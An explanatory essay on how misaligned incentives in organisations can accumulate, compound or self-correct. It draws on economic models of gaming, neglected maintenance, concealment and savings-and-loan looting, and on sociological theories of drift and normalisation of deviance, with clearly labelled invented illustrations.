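# Do misaligned incentives in organisations compound into costly failures? Theory, evidence and institutional case studies

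## What it means for misaligned incentives to compound

Incentive misalignment is a gap between what an organisation rewards and what it exists to achieve. Most organisations have some of it. Schools exist to educate children, but governments judge them by test scores. A bank may want loyal customers but reward its staff for the number of accounts they open, as Wells Fargo did. Management scholars, economists and sociologists have spent decades studying why such gaps appear and how to close them, but it is less clear what happens when nobody does. The damage might continue at the same rate for years, fade as people notice it, or compound, with existing damage causing more, until it leads to a failure far worse than the original fault. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that companies building artificial intelligence face the same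 organisational dynamics that preceded the *Challenger* shuttle disaster and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

### A rewarded proxy measure

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), the management scholar Steven Kerr's update of his 1975 article, describes a claims office at a large insurer. The firm wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, but accuracy is hard to observe, so managers counted returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained when they were underpaid but mostly kept quiet when they were overpaid. Doctors' statements often left it unclear which of two operations had taken place, and writing to ask would have lowered the share of claims paid within two days, which managers also tracked. New staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

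The number of complaints is a proxy measure, a quantity that an organisation measures and rewards in place of a goal that is harder to measure. Paying doubtful claims at the higher rate to keep complaints down is gaming, which means improving the proxy measure without advancing the goal. Gaming need not involve lying. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in the English health service, describe it as "hitting the target and missing the point", and they include cases where people let their work slip in areas that no target covers.

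The insurer gave outstanding clerks an annual rise of 5 per cent, nearly everyone else 4, and clerks guilty of gross negligence 3. Kerr writes that these pay rules made the situation worse, but in his account they also partly offset the incentive to overpay. Since an error reduced a clerk's rise by only one percentage point, employees tended to ignore the pay-it-out rule. Kerr's example establishes a misaligned incentive, but he gives no figures on whether the overpayments rose, fell or held steady over time.

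The firm probably could not have avoided the problem entirely by rewarding accuracy itself. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that proxies are almost inevitable in any complex system with a goal, because the people in charge often cannot observe the goal directly, cannot foresee every consequence of what others do, and need a common scale to rank options. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* adds that a measure used to settle a competition today cannot contain information about how things turn out years later. This limit matters when harm builds slowly. Journal editors, for example, would like to know whether a finding will replicate before they accept the paper, but that information does not exist yet.

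John and colleagues expect that once rewards depend on a proxy measure, the measure will come under pressure wherever people can raise it in ways that bypass the goal. Those ways are often easier. This is the mechanism behind Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

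*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formally distinguishes the weak and strong forms. Let M be the proxy measure and G the goal, and consider E[G | M > m], the average level of the goal among cases where the measure exceeds some bar m. If M and G stay correlated as m rises, and the average climbs to its maximum, the measure is still useful. If the correlation disappears, further effort on M probably does nothing for G, which is the weak form. If the average falls towards its minimum, the strong form holds. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the tails of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often extreme mismatches occur.

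However, the bar m describes how hard people push on the measure. The formula does not include time, so it cannot show whether the loss grows. An organisation can push a measure well into the harmful range and then lose the same amount every year.

### Three patterns of harm over time

Harm from a misaligned incentive can follow three broad patterns. In accumulation, harm adds up at a steady rate for as long as its cause remains. In compounding, harm makes further harm larger, more likely or harder to correct. In self-correction, harm sets off a response that reduces it.

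Illustration, with invented figures: a misaligned incentive costs an organisation 1 unit in its first year, and nobody removes it for ten years.

| Pattern | Change in the yearly loss | Loss in year 10 | Total after 3 years | Total after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | none | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Compounding | grows 30% a year | 10.6 | 4.0 | about 43 |
| Self-correction | shrinks 30% a year | 0.04 | 2.2 | about 3 |

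The totals come from the sum of a geometric series, (gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1), where n is the number of years and g is 1.3 for growth and 0.7 for decline. The rate of 30 per cent is arbitrary, and real losses do not follow smooth curves, but the table still shows why compounding is hard to catch. After three years the totals are 3 for the steady loss, 4 for the growing one and about 2 for the declining one, and a manager with ordinary, noisy accounts could easily confuse them. In the tenth year alone, the compounding loss is larger than the steady loss's total for the whole decade.

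The definition covers harm that becomes more likely as well as harm that becomes larger, and financial losses measure only the size. Evidence that harm has become more likely is easy to misread. If a plant has a constant 2 per cent risk of a serious accident each year, its chance of at least one in ten years is about 18 per cent. If the first accident happens in year nine, the risk will seem to have been rising, even though it stayed the same throughout. A late disaster is therefore weak evidence of compounding unless something else indicates that the risk was rising.

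What separates the patterns is feedback. Maruyama (1963), in *The Second Cybernetics*, complained that students of self-regulating systems had concentrated on loops that counteract a deviation, as a thermostat does, and had paid less attention to loops that amplify one. Both could run in the same claims office. If surgeons noticed that vague statements earned them more and began to write vaguer ones, each overpayment would help to cause the next. If the finance department noticed the rising cost and audited a sample of claims, the overpayments would shrink. (Kerr reports neither.)

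Scholars have proposed several amplifying loops of this kind. Bevan and Hood describe a "Gresham's law" of gaming, after the principle that bad money drives out good. Honest managers learn that they put themselves at a disadvantage by not gaming the targets, and some of them start. If the remaining honest managers then look worse by comparison, the pressure on them increases. Kerr's list of common follies includes another possible loop. Firms hope that employees will report bad news early, but they often reward good news whether or not it is true. An organisation that does this loses the information it needs to find its other misaligned incentives.

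But a feedback loop can repeat without making the problem worse. Soviet planners based next year's target on this year's output, so factory managers took care not to exceed the plan by much. Bevan and Hood call this a ratchet effect. It can hold output below what the factory could produce year after year, but the shortfall need not widen. In other settings, the people who set the standard raise it to match the gaming. John and colleagues think this drove grade inflation in schools, and they point out that some inflated measures remain informative. They also say that pressure on a proxy measure does not guarantee that it fails, because competition, oversight or collapse may limit how far it diverges from the goal.

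### What a case has to show

Four things need to hold before a case supports the claim that misaligned incentives compounded into a costly failure:

1. The incentive existed.
2. It changed behaviour.
3. The effect grew through a feedback that can be named.
4. Earlier correction would have cost less.

Even establishing that an incentive is misaligned can be difficult. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, reply to Kerr that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward which looks foolish against one goal may sensibly protect the other. A hospital that rewards short waiting times may still care about the quality of care. Kerr himself allows that some of his examples may be hypocrisy, where the people giving the rewards got exactly the behaviour they wanted. A claim of misalignment therefore needs some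 evidence of what the organisation was for and that its rewards worked against it, not just a mismatch between its bonus scheme and its mission statement.

Kerr's article describes how Broward County, Florida, had three court-appointed experts examine each elderly or disabled person whose competence was in question. Psychiatrists earned $325 if they found the person incapacitated and $125 if they did not. Of 598 proceedings completed in 1993, 570 (95 per cent) ended in a verdict of incapacity. The fees clearly favoured that finding, but the rate alone cannot show whether they influenced the verdicts, because families and officials may have brought only the clearest cases. A useful comparison would be the rate in a similar county that paid the same fee for either finding, or in Broward before the fees diverged. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) makes the related criticism that much research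 on pay treats measurement and reward as sufficient to produce a behaviour, and neglects the other means that companies use.

To show compounding, one has to name the feedback by which this year's harm made next year's worse, and then find evidence of it in the record. A rising loss is often called compounding, but it isn't sufficient evidence because losses can also grow with the business. If the insurer had sold 30 per cent more policies every year, its overpayments would probably have risen by about 30 per cent a year as well, even with each clerk behaving exactly as before.

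Correcting a misaligned incentive early reduces losses even when they simply accumulate, because each year of waiting adds another year's loss. When losses compound, each year of delay adds a larger loss than the one before. In the illustration, year two adds 1.3 and year ten adds 10.6. But managers cannot know in advance which of their many misaligned incentives will grow, and if most of them would have stayed small or faded, fixing every one at once could cost more than it saves.

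John and colleagues retell an old story from colonial Hanoi that is useful for testing the four conditions. In 1902, French officials who feared plague offered a bounty for dead rats, and later a cent for each tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but live rats without tails began to appear around the city, and some people bred rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged. The incentive is on record, and it changed behaviour, because people had no reason to farm rat tails without the bounty. Ending the scheme before the farms existed would have released no farmed rats. It is less certain that the farming fuelled its own growth. Bounty money could have paid for bigger farms, which would have earned more bounty money, but the story includes no counts. Hanoi is therefore good evidence that a misaligned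 incentive can become harder to undo, but only suggestive evidence that it fed on itself.

### Rival explanations

A costly failure in an organisation with bad incentives is not always a failure caused by them. Four other explanations come up repeatedly.

The simplest alternative explanation is plain error, since people with sound incentives also misjudge things. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI systems with earlier technological disasters, lists poor risk perception, weak internal controls and poor communication among the preconditions of disaster, alongside short-term financial thinking and cultures of "no bad news". In one of its examples, developers who were openly worried about bias chose a proxy variable that hid the bias from them. As far as that account goes, they had no reward for getting it wrong. The direction of mistakes can help distinguish error from incentive,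 because honest mistakes should fall on both sides, whereas the insurer's system pushed clerks towards overpayment. This check is imperfect because organisations often underestimate risk systematically, and that bias also runs one way.

Technical novelty is a stronger rival explanation where the technology is new or intricate. The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" holds that complexity and tight coupling, where trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, can make failures hard to understand or contain by examining components one at a time. On this view, a well-run organisation with good incentives could still suffer the accident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) cautions that anyone applying Perrow's theory to a particular system has to identify the interactions that mattered. That requirement is fair, and anyone claiming that misaligned incentives compounded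 must likewise identify the feedback involved. Novelty is also a weaker explanation when the same fault has already produced warnings.

Scarce resources can produce the same neglect as a bad incentive. A ward with too few nurses will skip checks whatever its managers reward. Comparing organisations that were equally poor but had different incentives can help separate the two explanations. The explanations overlap when managers chose the shortage, for example by cutting staff to meet a financial target, and then it makes little sense to treat them as alternatives.

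Organisations tend to find it most convenient to blame individual wrongdoing, and sometimes they are right. Bevan and Hood cite Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998 and seemed able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion. Targets do not explain his killings. They contrast his case with the Bristol Royal Infirmary, whose children's heart surgery unit had very high death rates in the 1990s. The hospital did not try to conceal the figures, and the official inquiry wrote that the story was "not an account of bad people". Bristol is evidence against individual malice as a general explanation, but not necessarily evidence for incentives, since Bevan and Hood present the hospital as an honest one that did not game its data.

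Formal models can show that a feedback loop is possible and under what conditions. Theories of organisational drift can suggest how small departures from safe practice build on one another. Experiments can test whether a reward changes behaviour, though in settings much simpler than a firm. Statistical studies can estimate how common and how large the effects are across many organisations. Inquiries can trace warnings and costs inside a single organisation, but usually one picked because it failed, which leaves out organisations that had the same incentives and did not fail. The public record on AI developers can document incentives and responses to warnings while events are still under way.

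## Economic models of distorted effort, neglected upkeep and concealment

Kerr's claims clerks had to keep complaints down, which managers could count, and pay the right amount, which managers could not. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) built a general model of such jobs to explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well and their workers respond strongly to bonuses. Earlier models, in which each worker had a single task, implied that those employers should pay for results.

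### A bonus for one of two tasks

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured work, and the worker divides effort among tasks that compete for time and attention. A bonus on one task makes people work harder, but it also pulls effort away from the others. Their leading example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not cover.

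Illustration, with invented figures: a teacher puts effort t1 into tested skills and t2 into everything else. The effort costs her (t1² + t2²)/2 + 0.5·t1·t2, and the last term is what makes the tasks compete, because work on one makes work on the other more tiring. She gets a satisfaction worth 1 from each unit of t2, which nobody measures, and a bonus of a for each unit of t1. She does best where the last bit of effort on each task costs exactly what it brings her:

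- t1 + 0.5·t2 = a
- t2 + 0.5·t1 = 1

Solving the pair of equations gives t1 = (a − 0.5)/0.75 and t2 = (1 − 0.5a)/0.75. The last column of the table is the value of both tasks to the school, assumed to be 1 per unit, plus the teacher's satisfaction and minus her effort cost. The bonus drops out because the school pays what the teacher receives.

| Bonus rate a | Effort on tested skills | Effort on the rest | Combined value to school and teacher |
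|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A school that looked only at test results would consider the highest bonus a success. Total effort also doubles from the first row to the last, so the teacher is not slacking.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus. If the school can measure tested skills perfectly, the formula reduces to a = v1 − 0.5·v2, where v1 is the value of a unit of tested skills and v2 is the value of a unit of the unmeasured task. If both are worth 1, the best rate is 0.5, which is too small to draw any effort into tested skills. If tested skills are worth 2 instead, the best rate is 1.5, and the teacher's effort on the unmeasured task falls to 0.33. Some neglect of that task is then worthwhile for the school, so evidence of distorted effort is not by itself evidence that the employer made a mistake.

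If effort moves freely between tasks and the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the best contract in the model has no bonus, even for a worker who does not mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners rarely pay builders extra for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. A builder rushing to earn the bonus would skimp on care that the homeowner cannot easily check. Employers can also split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with a bonus and the rest to another on a fixed wage, or they can make the worker the owner. Fast-food franchisees owned their restaurants and bore the cost if they became run-down. They kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of near-identical company-owned branches, who mostly did not bear that cost, typically got no explicit incentive pay.

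In this static model, the worker makes what Holmstrom and Milgrom call a "one-time choice" of effort. They show that the answer is the same if the worker can adjust continuously, because the worker then chooses constant effort whatever has happened so far. They think the model suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. If the school keeps its bonus at 2, the teacher neglects the rest of her job equally each year. Repeating the model therefore produces a steady loss from distorted effort, and nothing in it makes the loss grow.

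### Borrowing from next year's earnings

Managers of listed companies can raise this year's profit by cutting spending whose purpose investors cannot see, such as extra attention to customers. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers who want a high share price can be trapped into making these cuts even though nobody is fooled. Many economists had doubted that managers would do this, since investors would see through it.

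In Stein's model, a company's reported earnings are its natural earnings plus whatever the manager "borrows" from next year, minus the cost of what she borrowed last year. She borrows by forgoing a worthwhile investment or selling an asset too early. Each additional dollar borrowed costs more, because managers sacrifice the weakest projects first. Investors cannot observe the borrowing, but they use current earnings to forecast later ones. The manager cares about today's share price because she expects to sell some of her shares.

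She therefore borrows until the last project she gives up would have returned h, where

1 + h = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r).

Here r is the discount rate, π is the fraction of her shares that she sells each year, and α is the amount by which one extra unit of current earnings raises investors' earnings forecast for every later year. If π is zero, h equals r and she turns down no worthwhile project. With r at 10 per cent, α at 0.5 and π at only 3 per cent, h is about 30 per cent. She then turns down a project that would earn 25 per cent, although any return above 10 per cent would benefit the company.

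Suppose natural earnings are 100 a year and she borrows 10 each year at a cost of 12 the next. The company reports 110 in the first year and 98 in every year after that. Investors know this and add the 2 back. She still can't stop, because the company would report 88 in the year she stopped, and investors who expected the usual borrowing would conclude that natural earnings had fallen to 90.

The company's loss stays at 2 a year indefinitely, because last year's borrowing lowers this year's earnings but does not change how much the manager wants to borrow now. Stein's result shows that a self-defeating incentive need not end in a crisis.

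Whether companies behave like this is harder to establish. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites surveys in which firms demanded returns above their cost of capital and gave up profitable investments to meet earnings targets, and both findings fit the model. The economist Michael Jensen took the opposite view, that market pressure disciplines managers who would otherwise waste money on pet projects. Companies tend to cut both costs and investment after debt-financed buyouts, which Stein concedes is consistent with either account. Accounting data will not easily settle the question, because managers have least reason to sacrifice the spending that shows up most clearly in the accounts.

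### Neglected upkeep and the capability trap

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention workers on piece rates who abuse the machines they use. Their model treats the damage as a loss to the machine's owner but leaves out its effect on workers' later output. Repenning and Sterman (2001) examine such delayed effects in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. They studied more than a dozen attempts to improve company processes, in industries from semiconductors to oil, and built models of what they saw. The central quantity in their models is capability, the amount a process yields per hour of work. Capability increases with upkeep and improvement and declines with wear.

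In an example with invented figures, a plant has 40 staff hours a week and spends 30 on production and 10 on upkeep. Its capability is 100 units per production hour, so it makes 3,000 units a week. Without upkeep, capability falls by 5 per cent a month. When a manager under pressure moves all the upkeep hours to production, weekly output rises at once to 4,000. It then falls to 3,095 after five months and 2,940 after six, which is below where it started. After a year it is about 2,160.

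Repenning and Sterman call this pattern "better-before-worse". Total output over the first twelve months is still about 2 per cent higher than if upkeep had continued, so a manager paid an annual bonus for output would receive it and might be promoted before the damage was obvious.

Simple wear of this kind does not compound by itself. Output falls by 200 units in the first month and by 190 in the second, so the monthly loss shrinks. Losses compound through what Repenning and Sterman call the reinvestment loop. When a process misses its target, people take time from upkeep to catch up, which lowers capability and widens the next shortfall.

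Suppose the manager must deliver exactly 3,000 units a week and cuts upkeep only as far as she needs to. Capability now falls in proportion to the upkeep that staff miss. A breakdown cuts capability from 100 to 95. Making 3,000 units then takes 31.6 hours, which leaves 8.4 for upkeep instead of 10, so capability falls again. This loop widens the gap between actual capability and 100 by 15 per cent a month, from 5 to 5.75 to 6.6. The plant keeps delivering its 3,000 units, so anyone watching output sees no problem until the twelfth month, when it misses the target even with all 40 hours spent on production.

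The longer the manager delays the repair, the more output she has to give up. To stop capability from falling, she has to put 10 hours a week back into upkeep and produce with the other 30. If she does so at once, output drops to 2,850 units a week, which is 150 below target. If she waits ten months, capability is about 80 and output drops to 2,400 units a week, which is 600 below target. This meets the condition that earlier correction would have meant a smaller loss, because the loop itself lowers capability while she waits.

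If the plant had a little slack, with 42 hours instead of 40, capability could fall as low as about 94 and still recover, because staff would have more than 10 hours left for upkeep. Below that level, the decline would begin as before. Two plants with the same targets and bonuses could therefore end up in very different states because one had slightly worse luck. This may partly explain what the subtitle of *Making the Numbers?* calls "the puzzle of only occasional disaster".

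Repenning and Sterman argue that managers miss the trap because they draw the wrong lesson from experience. In their example, a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each employee and turns up the pressure. Employees find two hours by cutting breaks and browsing, and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees six extra hours and concludes that people had been lazy. When the process deteriorates months later, the obvious conclusion is that they have slacked off again. The trap can also change whom the organisation rewards. Firms in constant crisis promote the people who rescue late projects, and those people then favour others like themselves. The paper's title comes from an engineer at a car company who complained that nobody got credit for preventing a problem.

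The best evidence comes from companies that recovered from neglected maintenance. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry leaders, while its plants ran 10 to 15 per cent less of the time. Repenning and Sterman trace this to cost cuts that began with the 1973 oil crisis. Breakdowns had to be repaired, so managers cut planned maintenance instead. This led to more breakdowns, which took still more mechanics away from planned work. A team at Du Pont turned a model of the problem into a role-playing game and took it round the plants. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent at plants that joined the programme, but rose by 7 per cent at 23 comparable plants that did not. BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same approach in 1994. Its maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in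 the first six months, but the time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 months to 58.

The Du Pont comparison is encouraging, but Repenning and Sterman do not describe any random assignment, and better-run plants may have been quicker to join. It is also stronger evidence about the loop than about incentives. At Lima, a team stopped the wasteful burning-off of butane in two weeks for $5,000, saving $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and how to solve it for eight years. Repenning and Sterman blame the delay on a belief that there was never time for such things, and they stress that talented and dedicated managers fall into the same trap. Either a bad incentive or an honest misjudgement about why output is low can start the loop or keep it going.

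### The arithmetic of concealment

Overloaded staff also hid problems. Engineers at one company that Repenning and Sterman studied called their weekly progress review the "liars' club", because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that somebody else's defects would be discovered first. Defects became much more expensive to fix when they were discovered late.

Stein's equation for reported earnings can show when hiding a shortfall forces people to hide more. His managers let the cost of last year's borrowing show, which is why the company reports 98 and not 100. Suppose instead that a manager has promised 100 and cannot be seen to miss it. She then has to cover this year's shortfall and also the cost of last year's cover-up:

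new concealment = this year's shortfall + (1 + i) × last year's concealment,

where i is the yearly cost of keeping the secret. This is an extension of Stein's equation, with a different assumption about what the manager wants.

Illustration, with invented figures: the amount that the manager has to conceal in each year.

| Year | One shortfall of 10, i = 10% | Shortfall of 10 every year, i = 0 | Shortfall of 10 every year, i = 10% |
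|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 30 | 33.1 |
| 5 | 14.6 | 50 | 61.1 |
| 10 | 23.6 | 100 | 159.4 |

If concealment costs nothing, the hidden total grows only when new shortfalls are added. If it costs 10 per cent of the hidden amount each year, and that cost is hidden too, the shortfall from a single bad year more than doubles by year ten. Growth is faster still if the percentage rises with the amount hidden, as the cost of borrowing does in Stein's model.

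Recovery gets harder too. A manager with 33 hidden at the end of year three has to beat her target by 3.3 the following year just to stop the hidden amount from growing. By the end of year ten, she would have to beat it by about 16. Confessing also becomes more painful, because the gap she would have to admit has grown from 10 to about 159. A manager who was too embarrassed to confess to the 10 is unlikely to confess later.

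Not every lie grows like this. If a company keeps a worthless asset on its books at a value of 10, the entry can stay unchanged until somebody checks it. A lie grows only if performance keeps falling short, hiding the shortfall costs money, or hiding one shortfall creates another. For example, a salesperson who records January's sale in December starts January one sale down and has to find an extra one to look normal. Larger lies may also be easier to spot, which could end the process early. How often real frauds grow is an empirical question that can't be settled by arithmetic.

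### Gambling and looting near insolvency

Under limited liability, a company's owners can lose their investment but do not have to pay its debts. When the company is near insolvency, this gives them a reason to worsen its finances.

In an invented example, a savings institution has assets of 95 and owes 100 to depositors, whom the government insures. If it closes today, the owners get nothing and the insurer pays 5. The owners could instead put everything into a gamble with an even chance of leaving assets of 110 or 60. The gamble loses 10 on average, but the owners' expected payoff rises from nothing to 5, because they keep 10 if they win and still get nothing if they lose. The insurer's expected loss rises from 5 to 20. If the gamble fails, the institution has 60 against debts of 100, and the owners then have a motive to take a bigger risk, because only an investment that gains more than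 two-thirds can bring them anything.

This was the standard economic explanation of the American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, when many government-insured lenders, known as thrifts, became insolvent. Akerlof and Romer (1993), in *Looting*, thought it missed much of what happened. Someone who gambles still hopes to win, and so cares whether borrowers repay. But many failed thrifts had kept poor records and checked little of what borrowers told them, and some had not even required an application.

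Akerlof and Romer suggest that the owners of such thrifts were not hoping to survive. Their model compares V*, the most a thrift can be worth if its owners run it well, with M*, the most the owners can extract before it fails. The owners run the thrift properly unless M* is larger than V*, in which case they take M* and let the thrift default. Suppose a thrift is worth 4 to its owners and loose accounting lets them pay themselves 6. They take the 6, and because they will never have to pay the debts, they would also accept a project that let them take 1 more but destroyed 30 in value. Where extraction is illegal, the expected cost of prosecution reduces M*, so weak enforcement makes looting more attractive.

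Construction loans were a favourite method, especially in Texas. A thrift would lend a developer enough to buy land, put up a building, pay himself a fee, pay the thrift a fee and cover the first few years of interest. The loan could not go into default in those years because the interest came out of the loan itself. The thrift booked the interest and fees as profit, which allowed its owners to take money out. Eventually the developer abandoned the project. Some of the finished buildings were so bad that the new owners' best option was to demolish them.

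The original losses came mainly from rising interest rates and had little to do with looting. By 1980 the thrift industry's debts exceeded its assets by more than $100 billion, and many honestly run thrifts had a negative net worth. The government did not want to pay for this openly, so it relaxed the rules. By January 1982 thrifts needed capital of only 3 per cent of their assets, down from 5, and regulators let insolvent ones stay open. Official accounting rules also helped to hide the losses. A thrift that took over another with debts $800 million greater than its assets could record the difference as an asset called goodwill and write it off over forty years.

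A shareholder in a stock thrift can extract the proceeds of a gamble or a swindle more easily than any individual can in a mutual thrift, which its depositors legally own. A rule change in the 1980s also let one person own an entire stock thrift. Between 1983 and 1988, 26.8 per cent of stock thrifts failed, against 8.1 per cent of mutuals. The mutuals' assets hardly changed between 1982 and 1987, while those of the stock thrifts more than quadrupled. Akerlof and Romer calculate that if every thrift had cost the government as much per dollar of assets as the mutuals did, the total would have been just under $60 billion in 1993 money, instead of about $140 billion.

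This is unusually good evidence that incentives made an existing loss grow, because both kinds of thrift started the decade with similar troubles. A comparison with mutual savings banks supports it. These banks held similar assets but had a stricter regulator, which restricted the weak ones and waited for interest rates to fall. Their rescue cost about $7 billion, or about $28 billion when scaled up to the size of the thrift industry. That is close to the $26.8 billion estimated from the mutual thrifts, in 1982 money.

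The gap of roughly $80 billion includes losses from honest gambles that failed as well as from looting. It may also reflect who bought stock thrifts and where they operated. Akerlof and Romer estimate that the thrifts where investigators most strongly suspected fraud cost $54 billion, a figure they describe as accurate only to an order of magnitude. It leaves out some suspect thrifts and probably includes some losses from the 1970s.

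Looting could also spread losses to people who took no part in it. Akerlof and Romer model a land market in which some developers know the true demand for buildings and the rest infer it from prices. When looters' money pushes up the price of land, the uninformed developers take this as a sign of demand and buy more. If only a tenth of developers are informed, the looters' effect on the price is ten times what it would be if all of them were. Dallas roughly fits the model. Its office vacancy rate reached 20 per cent in 1983 and 32 per cent in 1986, but developers kept building on a large scale until 1988. Honest developers also went bankrupt when the boom ended.

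### Conditions for growth, steady loss and recovery

These models differ mainly in how much harm carries over from one year to the next. Next year's harm can be written as a fresh amount, s, plus this year's harm multiplied by a carry-over factor, g. In the teacher's case g is zero, so the bonus does the same damage every year. Stein's manager also does the same damage each year.

If g is between 0 and 1, harm rises and then levels off. With s at 10 and g at 0.5, yearly harm goes from 10 to 15 to 17.5 and eventually settles at 20. Harm accelerates only if g is above 1, because each round of damage then causes a larger round of new damage. In the costly cover-up g is 1.1, and in the plant without slack it is 1.15.

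A problem corrects itself only if nothing new is added to it and the carry-over factor is below 1, so that less of it remains each period. In the plant, spare hours can make this possible if the first shock is small enough. A manager who reports a bad year honestly has nothing to carry forward. Ownership can have a similar effect, because a franchisee who lets the kitchen deteriorate bears the cost and so has a reason to repair it.

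A compounding loss can continue only while there are resources to sustain it. The plant's decline becomes visible when the 40 hours run out, and a manager who borrows from next year eventually has nothing left to borrow. Akerlof and Romer point out that private lenders will not keep lending on terms that let borrowers exploit them, but a government can, because it can tax. Thrifts could raise more money whenever they wanted by offering depositors a higher interest rate, and because their deposits were insured, depositors had no reason to ask how the thrift would use the money.

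## Sociological theories of gradual organisational failure

The owners of a looted thrift knew that it would fail, but researchers who study industrial disasters have more often described people who thought they were doing their jobs properly while their organisation became more dangerous. Four theories of how this happens have shaped the field, and they differ greatly in how much they attribute to incentives.

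### Warnings that nobody puts together

The British sociologist Barry Turner studied public inquiries into disasters and argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that such disasters develop over years, which he called the incubation period. One of the inquiries concerned the Welsh village of Aberfan, where a tip of coal waste slid onto the village in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children at school. Local officials had written to the National Coal Board three years earlier about the danger from slurry behind the school.

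*Barry Turner* (Bills and colleagues, 2023) describes Turner's stages of a disaster. An organisation starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and matching precautions. During incubation, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but people overlook or misread them. An incident then exposes the problem, and the disaster follows. After the rescue, the organisation revises its beliefs.

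Turner gave several reasons why the warnings stay hidden. People concentrate on a "decoy" problem and miss a bigger one, or they dismiss complaints from outsiders. Information is scattered among people who never share it. Some rules are so out of date that nobody notices when staff break them. People are also reluctant to fear the worst.

Incentives play only a small part in this theory. Turner came closest to discussing them when he wrote about power, since powerful groups can decide which hazards an organisation officially recognises. He also thought that a hierarchy could amplify a mistake made near the top, because subordinates carry it out as diligently as they would a good decision. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, adds that problems "build up and intensify" when nobody acts on the warnings. But incubation doesn't require compounding, because unrelated faults can accumulate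 without making each other worse.

### Pressure towards cheaper and easier work

Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, gave incentives a much larger role. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement within a space bounded by economic failure, excessive workload and unsafe work. Staff constantly vary how they do a job, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. Managers press for cheaper variations and workers prefer easier ones. Both pressures push the work away from the economic and workload boundaries and towards the safety boundary.

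Losses of safety margin accumulate, and the organisation's safeguards make them hard to see. In a plant with several layers of protection, for example, skipping one usually has no visible effect.

Suppose a plant has four independent safeguards, each of which fails one time in ten, and an accident happens only if all four fail. Each time a hazard arises, the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000. If one department stops using its safeguard, the chance rises to 1 in 1,000. A second lapse raises it to 1 in 100 and a third to 1 in 10. The third lapse adds a hundred times as much risk as the first, although the people responsible for it may have done nothing worse. The lapses compound because each one makes the next more dangerous.

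Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. Separate decisions about added equipment, lorry loads, passenger numbers, schedules and berths had all made the accident more likely. The people making these decisions were trying to save money or time in their own departments, and none of them could easily see how the decisions combined. Rasmussen thinks that if one final mistake had not triggered such an accident, another probably would have done so later. This is plausible, but one case is not enough to confirm it.

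Rasmussen doubts that widening the safety margin helps much, because people tend to adapt and use it up. He also argues that safety campaigns work only while they counter the pressure to cut costs. He prefers to make the safety boundary visible and let people practise working near it. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift he described in a computer simulation. This shows that his assumptions can produce the drift, but not that real organisations satisfy them.

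### How a departure becomes normal

A worker in Rasmussen's model might know that she is cutting corners. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the concept of normalisation of deviance to explain how people can stop seeing such behaviour as deviant. She developed the idea from the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, but those flights had returned safely.

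The process starts when somebody notices a departure from the standard and judges it acceptable on that occasion. When nothing bad happens, the next person takes that as evidence that the departure is safe. In time the departure becomes normal practice, and people judge the next departure against it. Each uneventful repetition therefore makes another more likely. Turner's theory does not depend on this feedback, and Rasmussen's leaves it mostly implicit.

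A run of successes hides the danger because people read too much into it. If a shortcut has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster with each use, there is still about a 60 per cent chance that the first 50 uses will all go well. A clean record of that length is only weak evidence of safety.

Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) extends this argument from a single organisation to the whole system around it, including the regulator. His best-known example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000, killing all 88 people on board, after a poorly greased screw mechanism in its tail failed. The interval between greasings had once been 300 flight hours, but by the time of the crash the airline had extended it in steps to about 2,550, and the regulator had accepted those steps.

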